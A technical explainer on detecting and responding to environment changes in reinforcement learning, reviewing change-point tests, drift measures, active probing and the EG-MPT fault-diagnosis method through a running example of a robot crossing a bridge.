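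Testers rarely know the new value of θ in advance. The score of the detector above rises on average only when θ is below about 0.89. If θ settles at 0.90, the score tends to fall, and an alarm comes only by chance. That does little harm here, because the bridge is still the better route at 0.90. Testers could tune the detector to 0.90 to catch such a change, but each step would then provide only 0.021 nats of evidence, and the delay would be about 120 crossings. An error in the old value can be worse, because if θ had been 0.88 all along, the detector would keep raising alarms even though the bridge hadn't changed.

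### Testing a stored record

In *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a test that works on existing data and doesn't require a known change. It examines the optimal Q-function, Q(a, s), which is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. On the bridge at θ = 0.95, its two values are 8.57 for crossing and 6 for the road. The null hypothesis is that this function stayed the same throughout the record. The alternative is that it changed at least once, abruptly or smoothly.

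One could also test for changes in the transitions and rewards, or in the optimal policy. Li and colleagues prove that, when states and actions are finite, constant transitions and rewards imply a constant optimal Q-function, which in turn implies a constant optimal policy. The reverse does not always hold. For example, when θ drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the value of crossing falls from 8.57 to 7.29, so the Q-function changes, but crossing is still the right choice. A positive result from a test of the Q-function therefore means that the returns the agent can expect have changed, but the best policy may be the same. Li and colleagues chose the Q-function partly because transition functions are hard to test when a state contains many measurements.

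The test splits the record at a candidate time u and estimates the Q-function separately from the data on each side. It then repeats this for other values of u and takes the largest weighted difference:

statistic = max over u of √[(u − T₀)(T − u) / (T − T₀)²] × average |Q before u − Q after u|

T₀ and T are the start and end of the record, and the average runs over the states and actions in the data. The square root gives less weight to splits near the ends, where one side has little data, and the test leaves out the most extreme splits. Suppose a record of 100 trips contains equal numbers of both routes, and θ drops from 0.95 to 0.80 halfway through. The value of crossing changes by 3.45, and the value of the road stays the same, so the average change is 1.73. With exact estimates, the split at trip 50 gives 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.86.

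Two other versions of the statistic use the largest difference for any state and action instead of the average. One of them also divides each difference by its estimated standard error, so that a poor estimate for a rarely visited state doesn't dominate.

The method tests whether a statistic is too large to be due to chance by simulating the values that estimation error alone would produce. It multiplies the prediction errors in the data by random numbers, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the original.

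The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The next state and expected reward depend only on the current state and action, and the influence of early states fades with time.
- The records come from independent subjects who share the same dynamics, so any change reaches them all at the same time.
- The policy that collected the data may vary over time, but it must depend only on the current state and try the relevant actions often enough.
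- The best action is unique in every state and better than the next best by a clear margin.

The last assumption fails when the bridge has θ near 0.843, because the two routes are then almost equally good. The need to try all relevant actions is a bigger obstacle for a deployed robot, because it may always take the same route.

To find the most recent change, Li and colleagues apply the test to an interval at the end of the record and extend it backwards until the test rejects. For the 100-trip record, testers might examine the last 30 trips, then the last 40, 50 and 60. If the test first rejects for the last 60 trips, the estimated change point is trip 50, where the last 50 trips begin. An agent can then learn from the data after that point.

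### Simulations and the medical interns

In a 2022 preprint of the paper, Li and colleagues simulated records of 100 steps from 25 or 100 subjects, with a change at step 50 in either the rewards or the transitions. Over 100 repetitions, the tests' false positive rate stayed near the intended 5%. The tests detected changes more often with more subjects, and they detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. Most estimated change points were close to step 50.

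A harder simulation, modeled on a study of medical interns, had 100 subjects, 50 steps and a change at step 25. Estimates of the change point clustered around step 30. When the tested interval began exactly at the change, the test rejected stationarity too often because the first few states still reflected the old conditions. The data can therefore look unstable for a while after the environment has settled.

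The researchers also let simulated agents relearn every 25 steps from the data collected after the latest detected change. The environment changed about every 50 steps, and each change reversed the effect of the agent's action. When that effect was strong, these agents did much better than agents that learned from all past data, and about as well as agents that knew the true change points.

The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent some interns messages encouraging physical activity. Each week for 26 weeks, every intern had a one-in-four chance of being in the group that got them. Li and colleagues searched the first 22 weeks for changes and used the last four to estimate how many steps a day the interns would take under different messaging policies.

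The test found a change for 141 interns in emergency medicine. A policy learned only from later data was estimated to yield 129 to 168 more steps a day than one learned from all the data, on a base of about 8,100. The test also found a change for 211 interns in paediatrics, but discarding the earlier data lowered the estimate by 42 to 112 steps. The pattern of p-values suggested that conditions had changed twice and ended up resembling the earlier ones, so the old data were still useful. The test found no change for 125 interns in family practice.

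The gains are small, and they are estimates from four weeks of data. Nobody sent messages according to the new policies.

### Comparing sequences of states

Some systems don't record rewards, or record them too late to be useful. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) compares the sequences of states that an agent visits, using measures such as the Levenshtein distance. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

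On the bridge, let S stand for a safe step and F for a fall. A successful crossing is SSS. A fall at the second step gives SF, which is two edits away from SSS. The average distance from SSS is 0.29 at θ = 0.95 and 1.05 at θ = 0.80, so testers could detect the change without seeing any rewards.

Lee and Shim compared ten such measures. In a 5 × 5 maze, an agent followed a fixed policy and moved in its intended direction with probability 0.8. They added random noise to the transition probabilities, ran 1,000 episodes, and tested whether the average distance from the ideal route had changed. They did this at four noise levels, with both a deterministic policy and a partly random one. In the second task, CartPole, they changed gravity or the pole's length in 14 small steps.

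The measures detected between 5 and 8 of the 8 changes in the maze, and between 8 and 14 of the 14 in CartPole. The only measure to detect all 22 was a similarity score based on dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that progress at different speeds. By the researchers' count, each measure had 24 comparisons without drift, and the only false alarm came from a measure based on the longest shared run of states. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 24 independent comparisons about 29% of the time.

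Other details make the results less convincing. With the partly random policy and no drift, the average score on one measure, Damerau similarity, was 0.26 in the detection experiment but about 0.40 in the false-alarm experiment. The strongest noise raised it only from 0.26 to 0.33, so something other than drift changed the score more than drift did. In CartPole, the researchers trained a new agent for each value of gravity or pole length, so differences between the agents may have caused the differences between the sequences. The tables also mark two CartPole results as significant although their p-values are 0.51 and 0.38.

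The distances don't show how large a change is, either. In the maze with the deterministic policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise, 2.19 at noise level 0.2 and 3.05 at 0.3. The experiments compared complete batches of episodes, so they didn't measure detection delay.

### When the agent is still learning

A learning agent can change the data it collects even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot crosses the bridge on 90% of trips and later, while experimenting, on 50%. Its average reward falls from 8.32 to 7.29 even though θ stays at 0.95. A detector that monitors average reward or compares sequences of states could therefore raise a false alarm. The bridge detector described earlier avoids this because it counts only what happens to each plank when the robot steps on it.

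*Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri) uses importance sampling to correct for the agent's learning. The detector compares two batches of data by estimating a third policy's return in each. For the robot, this policy might cross on 70% of trips. In the early batch, each crossing gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 and each road trip 0.3/0.1. In the later batch, the weights are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5. Both batches then give an expected return of 7.80, so the apparent drop disappears.

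The detector compares the current batch with the one from ten learning iterations earlier. It adds 1 to a score if the estimates differ significantly and otherwise subtracts 1, with a minimum score of zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. With a 5% error rate per comparison, the paper's formula gives an average of about 8,000 comparisons before a false alarm. This average depends strongly on the choice of the third policy. In a simple one-step task, a poor choice raised the error rate to 11%, which would shorten the average to about 800.

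Canonaco and colleagues tested the detector on two simulated tasks, Pendulum and Mountain Car, by gradually adding an error to the agent's velocity reading. They ran each setting 50 times and reported no false alarms and no missed changes. The average delay ranged from 3.7 to 4.8 iterations across settings. Each iteration contained 100 episodes, so the alarm came after roughly 370 to 480 episodes. A simulator can run that many quickly, but a robot that makes one trip a day would need more than a year.

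The experiments give little evidence about the long-run rate of false alarms. Each setting included only about 1,000 comparisons before the change, totaled across all 50 runs, so seeing no false alarms is expected if they occur once in 8,000 comparisons.

The timing of the changes also made them easier to detect. The detector stores ten batches, compares the next ten with them, and then starts again with new ones. The researchers introduced every change just as a round of comparisons began, so all ten stored batches came from before the change and all ten batches compared with them came from after it. If a sudden change came just as the detector started storing new batches, both sets would come from the new conditions, and the detector would probably miss it. With these settings, a sudden change at 5 of the 20 possible positions in the cycle gives fewer than the three comparisons needed for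 an alarm.

Importance sampling also works badly if the agent's policy changes a lot between batches. If the robot crossed on 99% of early trips, each early road trip would get a weight of 30, and a few of them would dominate the estimate. Canonaco and colleagues therefore started the detector only after the agent had finished its main learning, and almost stopped further learning until the detector raised an alarm. Their evidence comes from an agent that was barely learning, and the method may do worse with one that is changing fast.

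### Gradual drift

Slow drift is hardest to detect when the baseline drifts too. Suppose θ falls by 0.001 per crossing, and testers compare each block of 20 crossings with the previous block. Near θ = 0.95, the expected share of safe crossings falls by about 5 percentage points from one block to the next, but the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so each comparison looks normal even though the bridge eventually becomes dangerous.

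The CUSUM detector does better because it always compares new data with θ = 0.95. By the same approximation, it would raise an alarm when θ had fallen to about 0.83, roughly a dozen crossings after the road became the better choice. The robot would have lost less than 2 units of reward by then. Testers should therefore keep a fixed reference from the original tests, even if they also use a recent one to catch sudden changes.

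### Changes that do not affect the return

Canonaco and colleagues ignore changes that don't affect the agent's performance, arguing that these matter less in practice. This avoids needless alarms. For example, if workers repaint the bridge and the robot takes a slightly different line across it, a detector that compares sequences of states might raise an alarm even though the robot performs as well as before.

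However, the safety risk can change even when the return doesn't. If θ drops to 0.90 while the reward for a successful crossing rises from 10 to 11.76, the average reward stays at 8.57, but the share of trips that end in a fall rises from 14% to 27%. Testers should therefore monitor return as well as every quantity in the pass criteria, including falls and near misses.

### What an alarm should trigger

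After an alarm, operators must decide whether to retest the agent, retrain it or switch to a fallback. The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine and how harmful a mistake would be.

Suppose real drops to 0.80 happen once in 2,000 crossings and false alarms once in 1,000. Then only about a third of alarms are genuine. The robot loses 2.57 in reward per trip if it moves to the road after a false alarm, and 0.88 if it stays on a weakened bridge. Judged by reward alone, it should switch only when the probability that the bridge has weakened is above about 75%.

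A retest can supply the missing evidence. If the testers make 20 new crossings with a test robot and require at least 14 to be safe, a sound bridge passes about 98% of the time and a weakened one about 7%. Failing the retest raises the probability that the bridge has weakened from 33% to about 96%, which justifies the switch. Passing lowers it to about 4%. The testers need new crossings because the data that set off the alarm were selected for being unusual.

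They should also repeat the agent's other tests under the new conditions, which the alarm identifies only roughly. When θ is 0.80, an estimate from about 49 steps has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.11, so the tests should cover values from about 0.69 to 0.91, on both sides of the break-even point. Any safety criteria should stay as strict as before, for the reason Fredericks and Cheng gave when they exempted safety tests from adaptation.

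If falls do serious damage, the team should switch to the fallback before retesting. Starting from a score of zero, the CUSUM detector with a threshold of ln 1000 can't raise an alarm until the robot has fallen at least five times. After a real drop in the success rate to 0.80, the robot would fall about ten times on average before the alarm. A team that can't accept five falls needs an earlier warning sign, such as how far the planks bend, and a rule that keeps the robot off the bridge until someone has inspected it.

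Retraining makes sense once the agent has performed badly in a retest under the new conditions. Li and colleagues learn a new policy from the data after the change, while Canonaco and colleagues clear the optimiser's record of past updates and raise the learning rate again. In their experiments, this led to higher returns than ordinary learning in four of five settings and made little difference in the fifth, where the change was mild. A team should keep the old data because earlier conditions can come back, as the paediatrics data show. The retrained agent has to pass its tests before it replaces the fallback. A detector that monitors returns or sequences of states also needs a new reference after retraining.

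Testers should schedule some retests even when there is no alarm. A small change can stay below the alarm threshold for a long time, and a robot that has settled on taking the road provides no data about the planks.

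## Probing for changes that normal behaviour hides

Suppose the robot has switched to the road, and workers then repair the bridge, so that θ rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Each trip by road now earns 2.57 less than crossing the bridge would, but the drift is dormant because the road earns 6 whatever the state of the bridge.

A dormant change can also be a loss. If a robot uses only some of its motors for its current job, another motor can weaken unnoticed until a new job needs it. To find either kind of change, the robot or its testers have to probe, which means taking an action to learn about the environment rather than to earn reward.

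### Why more data does not help

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, give an exact definition. A change is dormant under the current policy π if

P(trajectory | π, no change) = P(trajectory | π, change)

for every possible trajectory up to the moment when the agent gets a new task. They prove that no passive detector, meaning one that only watches what the policy does anyway, can find such a change. The argument has four steps:

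1. The probability of a trajectory is a product. Each step contributes the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state.
2. The policy's probabilities are the same with and without the change.
3. The environment's probabilities differ only for certain actions in certain states. If the policy never takes those actions there, every trajectory that can occur has the same probability in both cases.
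4. A detector turns a trajectory into a decision. Since the trajectories are equally probable in both cases, so are the decisions, and the detector raises an alarm after a real change exactly as often as it raises a false one.

Suppose a change has happened in half of all cases, and the detector raises an alarm with probability q either way. It is right in q of the cases with a change and 1 − q of those without, so its accuracy is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, the same as tossing a coin. This holds for any number of trips by road. Learning doesn't help either, because until the agent takes an affected action, its data and therefore its updates are the same whether or not a change has happened.

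The proof covers only data that the policy produces, so a worker who inspects the planks can still report the repair. It also assumes that the policy never takes the affected action. A robot that crosses by mistake once in 1,000 trips does collect evidence, but it would need about 26,000 trips to reach the alarm threshold used below.

Control engineers have long worked on the same problem in machines. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a minimal example with two control inputs. In the faulty system, the second input has half its normal effect. While the controller keeps that input at zero, the healthy and faulty models predict identical measurements. The paper also mentions lightly tapping the brakes to expose a fault that ordinary driving hides.

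They also measure how well a sequence of inputs separates the possible faults. For a single measurement, the formula is

diagnosability = smallest average of (difference between predictions)² / variance of the prediction error

where "smallest" means the value for the wrong explanation that is hardest to rule out. In the example it is zero while the second input is zero. Doubling a nonzero input doubles the difference between the predictions and quadruples the measure, so a stronger probe needs fewer repetitions.

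### How often to probe

A robot that normally takes the road could cross the bridge on one trip in ten as a probe. While θ is 0.80, each crossing yields 0.88 less reward than taking the road, which averages to 0.088 less per trip.

To look for an improvement, testers can run the cumulative-sum detector in the opposite direction. A safe step now adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 nats to the score, and a fall subtracts 1.39. Once θ has risen to 0.95, the average evidence per step is

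0.95 × 0.172 − 0.05 × 1.386 = 0.094 nats

and the score reaches the threshold of ln 1000 after about 74 steps. A crossing at θ = 0.95 averages 2.85 steps, so the robot needs about 26 crossings, which take roughly 260 trips. It makes about 232 of those trips by road and loses 2.57 on each, almost 600 in total.

If the robot probes on a fraction p of its trips, the delay is about 26/p trips and the loss during the delay is about 66 × (1 − p)/p. The last two columns of the table add the loss from probing before the repair.

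| Probing rate | Cost per trip before the repair | Delay after the repair | Loss during the delay | Total if the repair comes after 1,000 trips | Total if it comes after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.44 | 52 trips | 66 | 506 | 4,466 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.18 | 129 trips | 265 | 441 | 2,025 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 258 trips | 597 | 685 | 1,477 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.04 | 516 trips | 1,261 | 1,305 | 1,701 |
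| 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 1,289 trips | 3,251 | 3,269 | 3,427 |

The best probing rate is about √(75/N) if the repair comes after N trips, or roughly one trip in four for N = 1,000 and one in twelve for N = 10,000. A team therefore needs some idea of how often the bridge improves and how long the improvement lasts. If the bridge weakens again after 100 trips, a robot that probes once in ten trips will probably miss the good period and waste its probes. The totals also leave out false alarms, each of which causes a loss of about 18 before the detector for a weak bridge sends the robot back to the road.

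Probing at a fixed rate is wasteful because it doesn't use the result of the last probe. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, proposed a version of the cumulative-sum detector that skips observations while the evidence points against a change. When the score falls below zero, the detector stops observing and raises the score by a small fixed amount for each observation it skips, until the score is back at zero. In their numerical tests, this did much better than skipping observations at random.

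On the bridge, an increase of 0.038 per skipped trip gives the same average of one crossing in ten while θ is 0.80. After a fall on the first plank, the robot takes the road for about 37 trips, but after a safe crossing it crosses again on the next trip. By a rough calculation, the robot would detect the repair after about 50 trips instead of 260, and lose about 70 during the delay instead of 600. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) reports that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, a detector of this kind can skip any fixed share of the observations before a change without lengthening the detection delay.

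Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, built scheduled probing into a reinforcement learning method. DARLING lets an ordinary learning algorithm run for most episodes. At regular intervals it takes over for one episode, chooses actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes in rewards and transitions. If it finds one, it restarts the learning algorithm. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the share of probing episodes before the kth restart is

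√(k × S × A × H) / (2 × √T × (log T)²)

The share grows with k, so DARLING probes more often in an environment that has already changed several times. For the bridge, with one state, two actions, one decision per trip and 10,000 trips, the formula gives one probe in about 12,000 trips, so the robot would probe only on its first trip. The formula is designed to make regret grow as slowly as possible over very long runs, so a team with a shorter run should work out its own rate.

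In ten simulated benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, DARLING earned more total reward than every method Gerogiannis and colleagues compared it with. Their proof requires random actions to reach every state with some minimum probability, which can be a demanding condition. If reaching a state takes ten correct choices between two actions, random probing reaches it about once in 1,024 probing episodes.

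### Choosing what to probe

The robot at the river has only one thing to probe, but a robot with many motors has to decide which to probe first, and each probe of a healthy motor delays finding a faulty one.

Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, studied this choice for a tester who sees only the data from the action just taken. If α is the permitted probability of a false alarm within a set period, then for very small α no method can have an average delay much below

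ln(1/α) / (evidence per use of the most informative action)

Crossing the repaired bridge gives about 0.27 nats of evidence per trip, and taking the road gives none. With α = 0.001, the limit is 6.91 / 0.27, or 26 trips, which matches the earlier calculation for a robot that always crosses. If no available action gives any evidence, the delay is infinite.

The tester doesn't know in advance which action is the most informative, so Gopalan and colleagues' method chooses a small share of its actions at random. It uses the resulting observations to estimate which change is most likely, and otherwise takes the action that would best reveal that change. On a simulated network of 25 locations, it took an average of 253 rounds to raise an alarm, compared with 764 for choosing actions uniformly at random. A detector that knew where to look took 31, so much of the method's delay came from finding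 the right location.

The method assumes that the tester knows how the system behaves before the change, has a finite list of possible changes, and can detect each one through at least one action. It also counts every action the same, whether it is a trip by road or a crossing that might destroy the robot.

Its limit on false alarms covers only an initial period of fixed length. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) points out that under such a limit, a detector can raise an alarm as soon as the period ends, whatever the data show, and have no delay for any later change. A limit on the average time between false alarms prevents this. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, extend the approach to cases where the tester knows neither the old nor the new behaviour, only that the average of at least one data source shifts.

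### Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport

An alarm alone doesn't tell a robot how to do its next job with a weak motor. Nguyen and Huynh designed Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT) to find a fault, estimate its severity and prepare a correction before the robot learns what its next task will be. They describe each actuator, such as a motor, by its effectiveness g. A healthy actuator has g = 1, and one with g = 0.35 delivers 35% of what the controller commands. The method works as follows:

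1. **Choose a diagnostic action.** Each one is a short pulse to one actuator. EG-MPT estimates how much the result would reduce the risk of misjudging where the fault is, gives more weight to actuators that future tasks are likely to need, and divides by the cost of the pulse. It picks the pulse with the highest result.
2. **Compare the response with a fault signature.** A model predicts the response of a healthy actuator and of one with a reference fault, here g = 0.35. The signature h is the difference between these predictions. The residual r is the difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction. The score is (r · h)/|h|, which is high when the response departs from normal in the direction the fault would cause.
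3. **Update the belief about location.** EG-MPT sorts the score into one of five ranges and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose an actuator has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a score in this range occurs in 60% of tests on faulty actuators but 5% of tests on healthy ones. The chance of a fault rises to 57%.
4. **Update the belief about severity.** If the score is in a range that is more likely with a fault than without, EG-MPT also uses its exact value. This condition is the "evidence gate".
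5. **Collect recovery data.** After an alarm, the robot can make a few more test movements, called recovery trajectories, chosen to reduce the uncertainty that matters most for future tasks.
6. **Correct the policy.** EG-MPT multiplies the command to each actuator by E[g]/E[g²], where E is the average over its beliefs.
7. **Deploy or fall back.** For each possible task, it calculates a lower bound on the return, the "certificate". It uses the corrected policy if the bound is high enough and a fallback policy otherwise.

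Suppose the signature h is (−3, −4) and the residual is (−2, −3). The score is 18/5 = 3.6, and dividing again by |h| = 5 gives 0.72. If the response grows in proportion to the fault, the actuator has lost 72% as much effectiveness as in the reference fault, so g is about 1 − 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.53. If EG-MPT later assigns equal probability to g = 0.4 and g = 0.6, it multiplies the command by 0.5/0.26 = 1.92.

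The severity estimate never affects the choice of the next diagnostic pulse or the timing of the alarm, so a poor severity model can spoil the correction without preventing the fault from being detected. "Transport" means reusing the severity evidence from diagnosis during recovery, which avoids repeating the pulse.

### Detection in simulated robots

Nguyen and Huynh tested EG-MPT on six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused actuator dropped to g = 0.35 at an unknown time. The robot could probe once every five rounds, and learned its next task between 15 and 35 rounds after the fault. All methods had the same probes and calibration data, and an alarm threshold set for a 5% chance of any false alarm in a healthy trial. The table gives the share of faults each method detected.

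| Robot | Actuators that might be faulty | EG-MPT | Best other method | Random probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 3.5% |

On Swimmer, every method succeeded. On Humanoid, the robot had about three to seven opportunities after the fault to test 16 actuators, and EG-MPT missed five out of six faults. Three of the other methods detected more. The return barely reflects these differences in detection, since every method scored about 0.99 out of 1 on Humanoid, including one that detected no faults.

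The main summary leaves out Humanoid and Swimmer. Across the other four robots, with two recovery trajectories, EG-MPT detected 75.6% of faults and random probing detected 33.9%. The average delay was 14.9 rounds for EG-MPT (roughly three opportunities to probe) and 20.3 for random probing (roughly four). These averages are hard to compare because Nguyen and Huynh measure delay up to the first alarm, and EG-MPT missed 24% of faults while random probing missed 66%.

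Random probing is also a weak baseline. A method that chose probes by the same rule as EG-MPT but analysed the responses differently detected 59.5% of changes, with a delay of 17.1 rounds. This suggests that EG-MPT's advantage over random probing comes more from how it chooses probes than from matching responses to a signature.

The corrected policy earned less than its certified lower bound in 15.4% of cases, above the nominal error level of 10%. With random probing, the rate was 20.2%. At the 10% level, the bound lies three standard deviations below the predicted average return, because it must hold for any distribution of returns. If returns were normally distributed, only about 0.13% would fall below it. The predictions behind the certificates must therefore have been much too confident or too high.

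In a test on two-legged walking robots with faults of unfamiliar severity, violations rose to 26.7%. Removing the evidence gate raised them to 29.3%. The gate made EG-MPT more cautious, increasing how often it fell back from 15% to 64% of cases.

### Mild faults and other weak spots

EG-MPT helps most when an actuator has lost most of its strength. The table shows how much return each method lost, compared with the best possible policy, in a test that combined a two-legged walker and a racing car.

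| Remaining effectiveness | EG-MPT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0888 | 0.0960 |
| 50% | 0.0396 | 0.0381 |
| 70% | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |

A mild fault changes the response so little that noise hides the difference. Such a fault also does less harm, so missing it matters less.

Nguyen and Huynh got a less favourable result on four of the simulated robots when they calibrated EG-MPT at g = 0.35 and tested it at 0.20, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. EG-MPT earned slightly more than the best other method at every severity on tasks that needed the faulty actuator. But the best other method had lower regret at every severity over the full mix of healthy and faulty trials, with 0.688 against EG-MPT's 0.753 at g = 0.80. A better estimate of severity didn't make up for mistakes about where the fault was, when to raise an alarm and when to fall back.

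The method also depends on a response that grows roughly in proportion to the fault. In a simulated battery pack, the response levels off, and EG-MPT ranked fifth of eight methods at correcting for the fault. In simulated supply chains, where a fault meant that suppliers delivered less than ordered, it wrongly marked contracts as ready in 4% to 8% of cases, versus about 1% or less for the best other method.

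### Assumptions behind the results

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* is a preprint, and its authors plan to release the code only once a venue accepts the paper. They adapted all the competing methods themselves so that every method could use the same probes. Their version of bandit quickest change detection adds an exploration bonus, whereas Gopalan and colleagues' original chooses actions at random, so the version's detection rate of 42.1% is weak evidence about the original algorithm. Gopalan and colleagues prove a limit on how short the detection delay can be, and their algorithm comes close to it under their assumptions. EG-MPT has no such guarantee, but it goes on to correct the policy after the alarm.

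EG-MPT assumes that at most one actuator is faulty and that the fault is a loss of effectiveness. The probabilities it assigns to "healthy" and to a fault in each listed actuator always add up to 100%, so it has to attribute evidence of any other fault, such as a broken sensor, to one of these options. Kong and colleagues instead test whether the data fit each listed fault and allow the answer "none of them". This test still needs inputs that make the unlisted fault visible.

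The simulated robots could also be reset to a saved state before every probe, which real robots cannot, so a pulse that left a robot off balance had no effect on what came next. The models that predicted healthy responses were trained on 500,000 recorded movements per robot. A team with a real machine would have to collect comparable data while the machine was known to be healthy.

### When a probe can do harm

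In the experiments, a diagnostic pulse carried a penalty of 0.01 per step and couldn't break anything. On the bridge, if a fall destroys the robot, it has less than a 2% chance of surviving the 26 crossings needed to confirm the repair. If the bridge is still weak, each probe has a 49% chance of destroying the robot. Searching for failures in a simulator avoids this danger but can't reveal the current value of θ, because the simulator contains only the value its authors gave it.

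A smaller probe may be enough. The robot could step onto the first plank and come back, which gives about a third as much evidence as a full crossing. It would need about 74 visits and would fall about four times, but always close to the bank. This works only if the first plank is typical of the others. Testers can also send a cheap test vehicle, or have someone inspect the bridge.

Engineers usually require a test signal to disturb normal operation as little as possible, according to *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017). Nguyen and Huynh apply this idea to a simulated power grid, where test pulses raise the output of some generators and lower that of others so that the total stays the same. Kong and colleagues let the engineer restrict probes to a set of permitted inputs. This restriction may exclude the only input that would expose a fault. The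 team then has to either accept the risk of using that input or avoid relying on the untested part.

Probes can also change what they measure. If the robot's weight lowers θ by 0.001 per crossing, probing once in ten trips means 100 probes in 1,000 trips, enough to lower a sound bridge's θ almost to the break-even point. The agent may also change if it learns from the probes, so DARLING keeps probe data away from the learning algorithm.

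The fallback also needs probing, because an agent that is doing well never uses it. A robot that always crosses the bridge cannot detect that a flood has washed out the road. Sending it by road once in 100 trips lowers the average reward per trip by about 0.026 while the bridge is sound.
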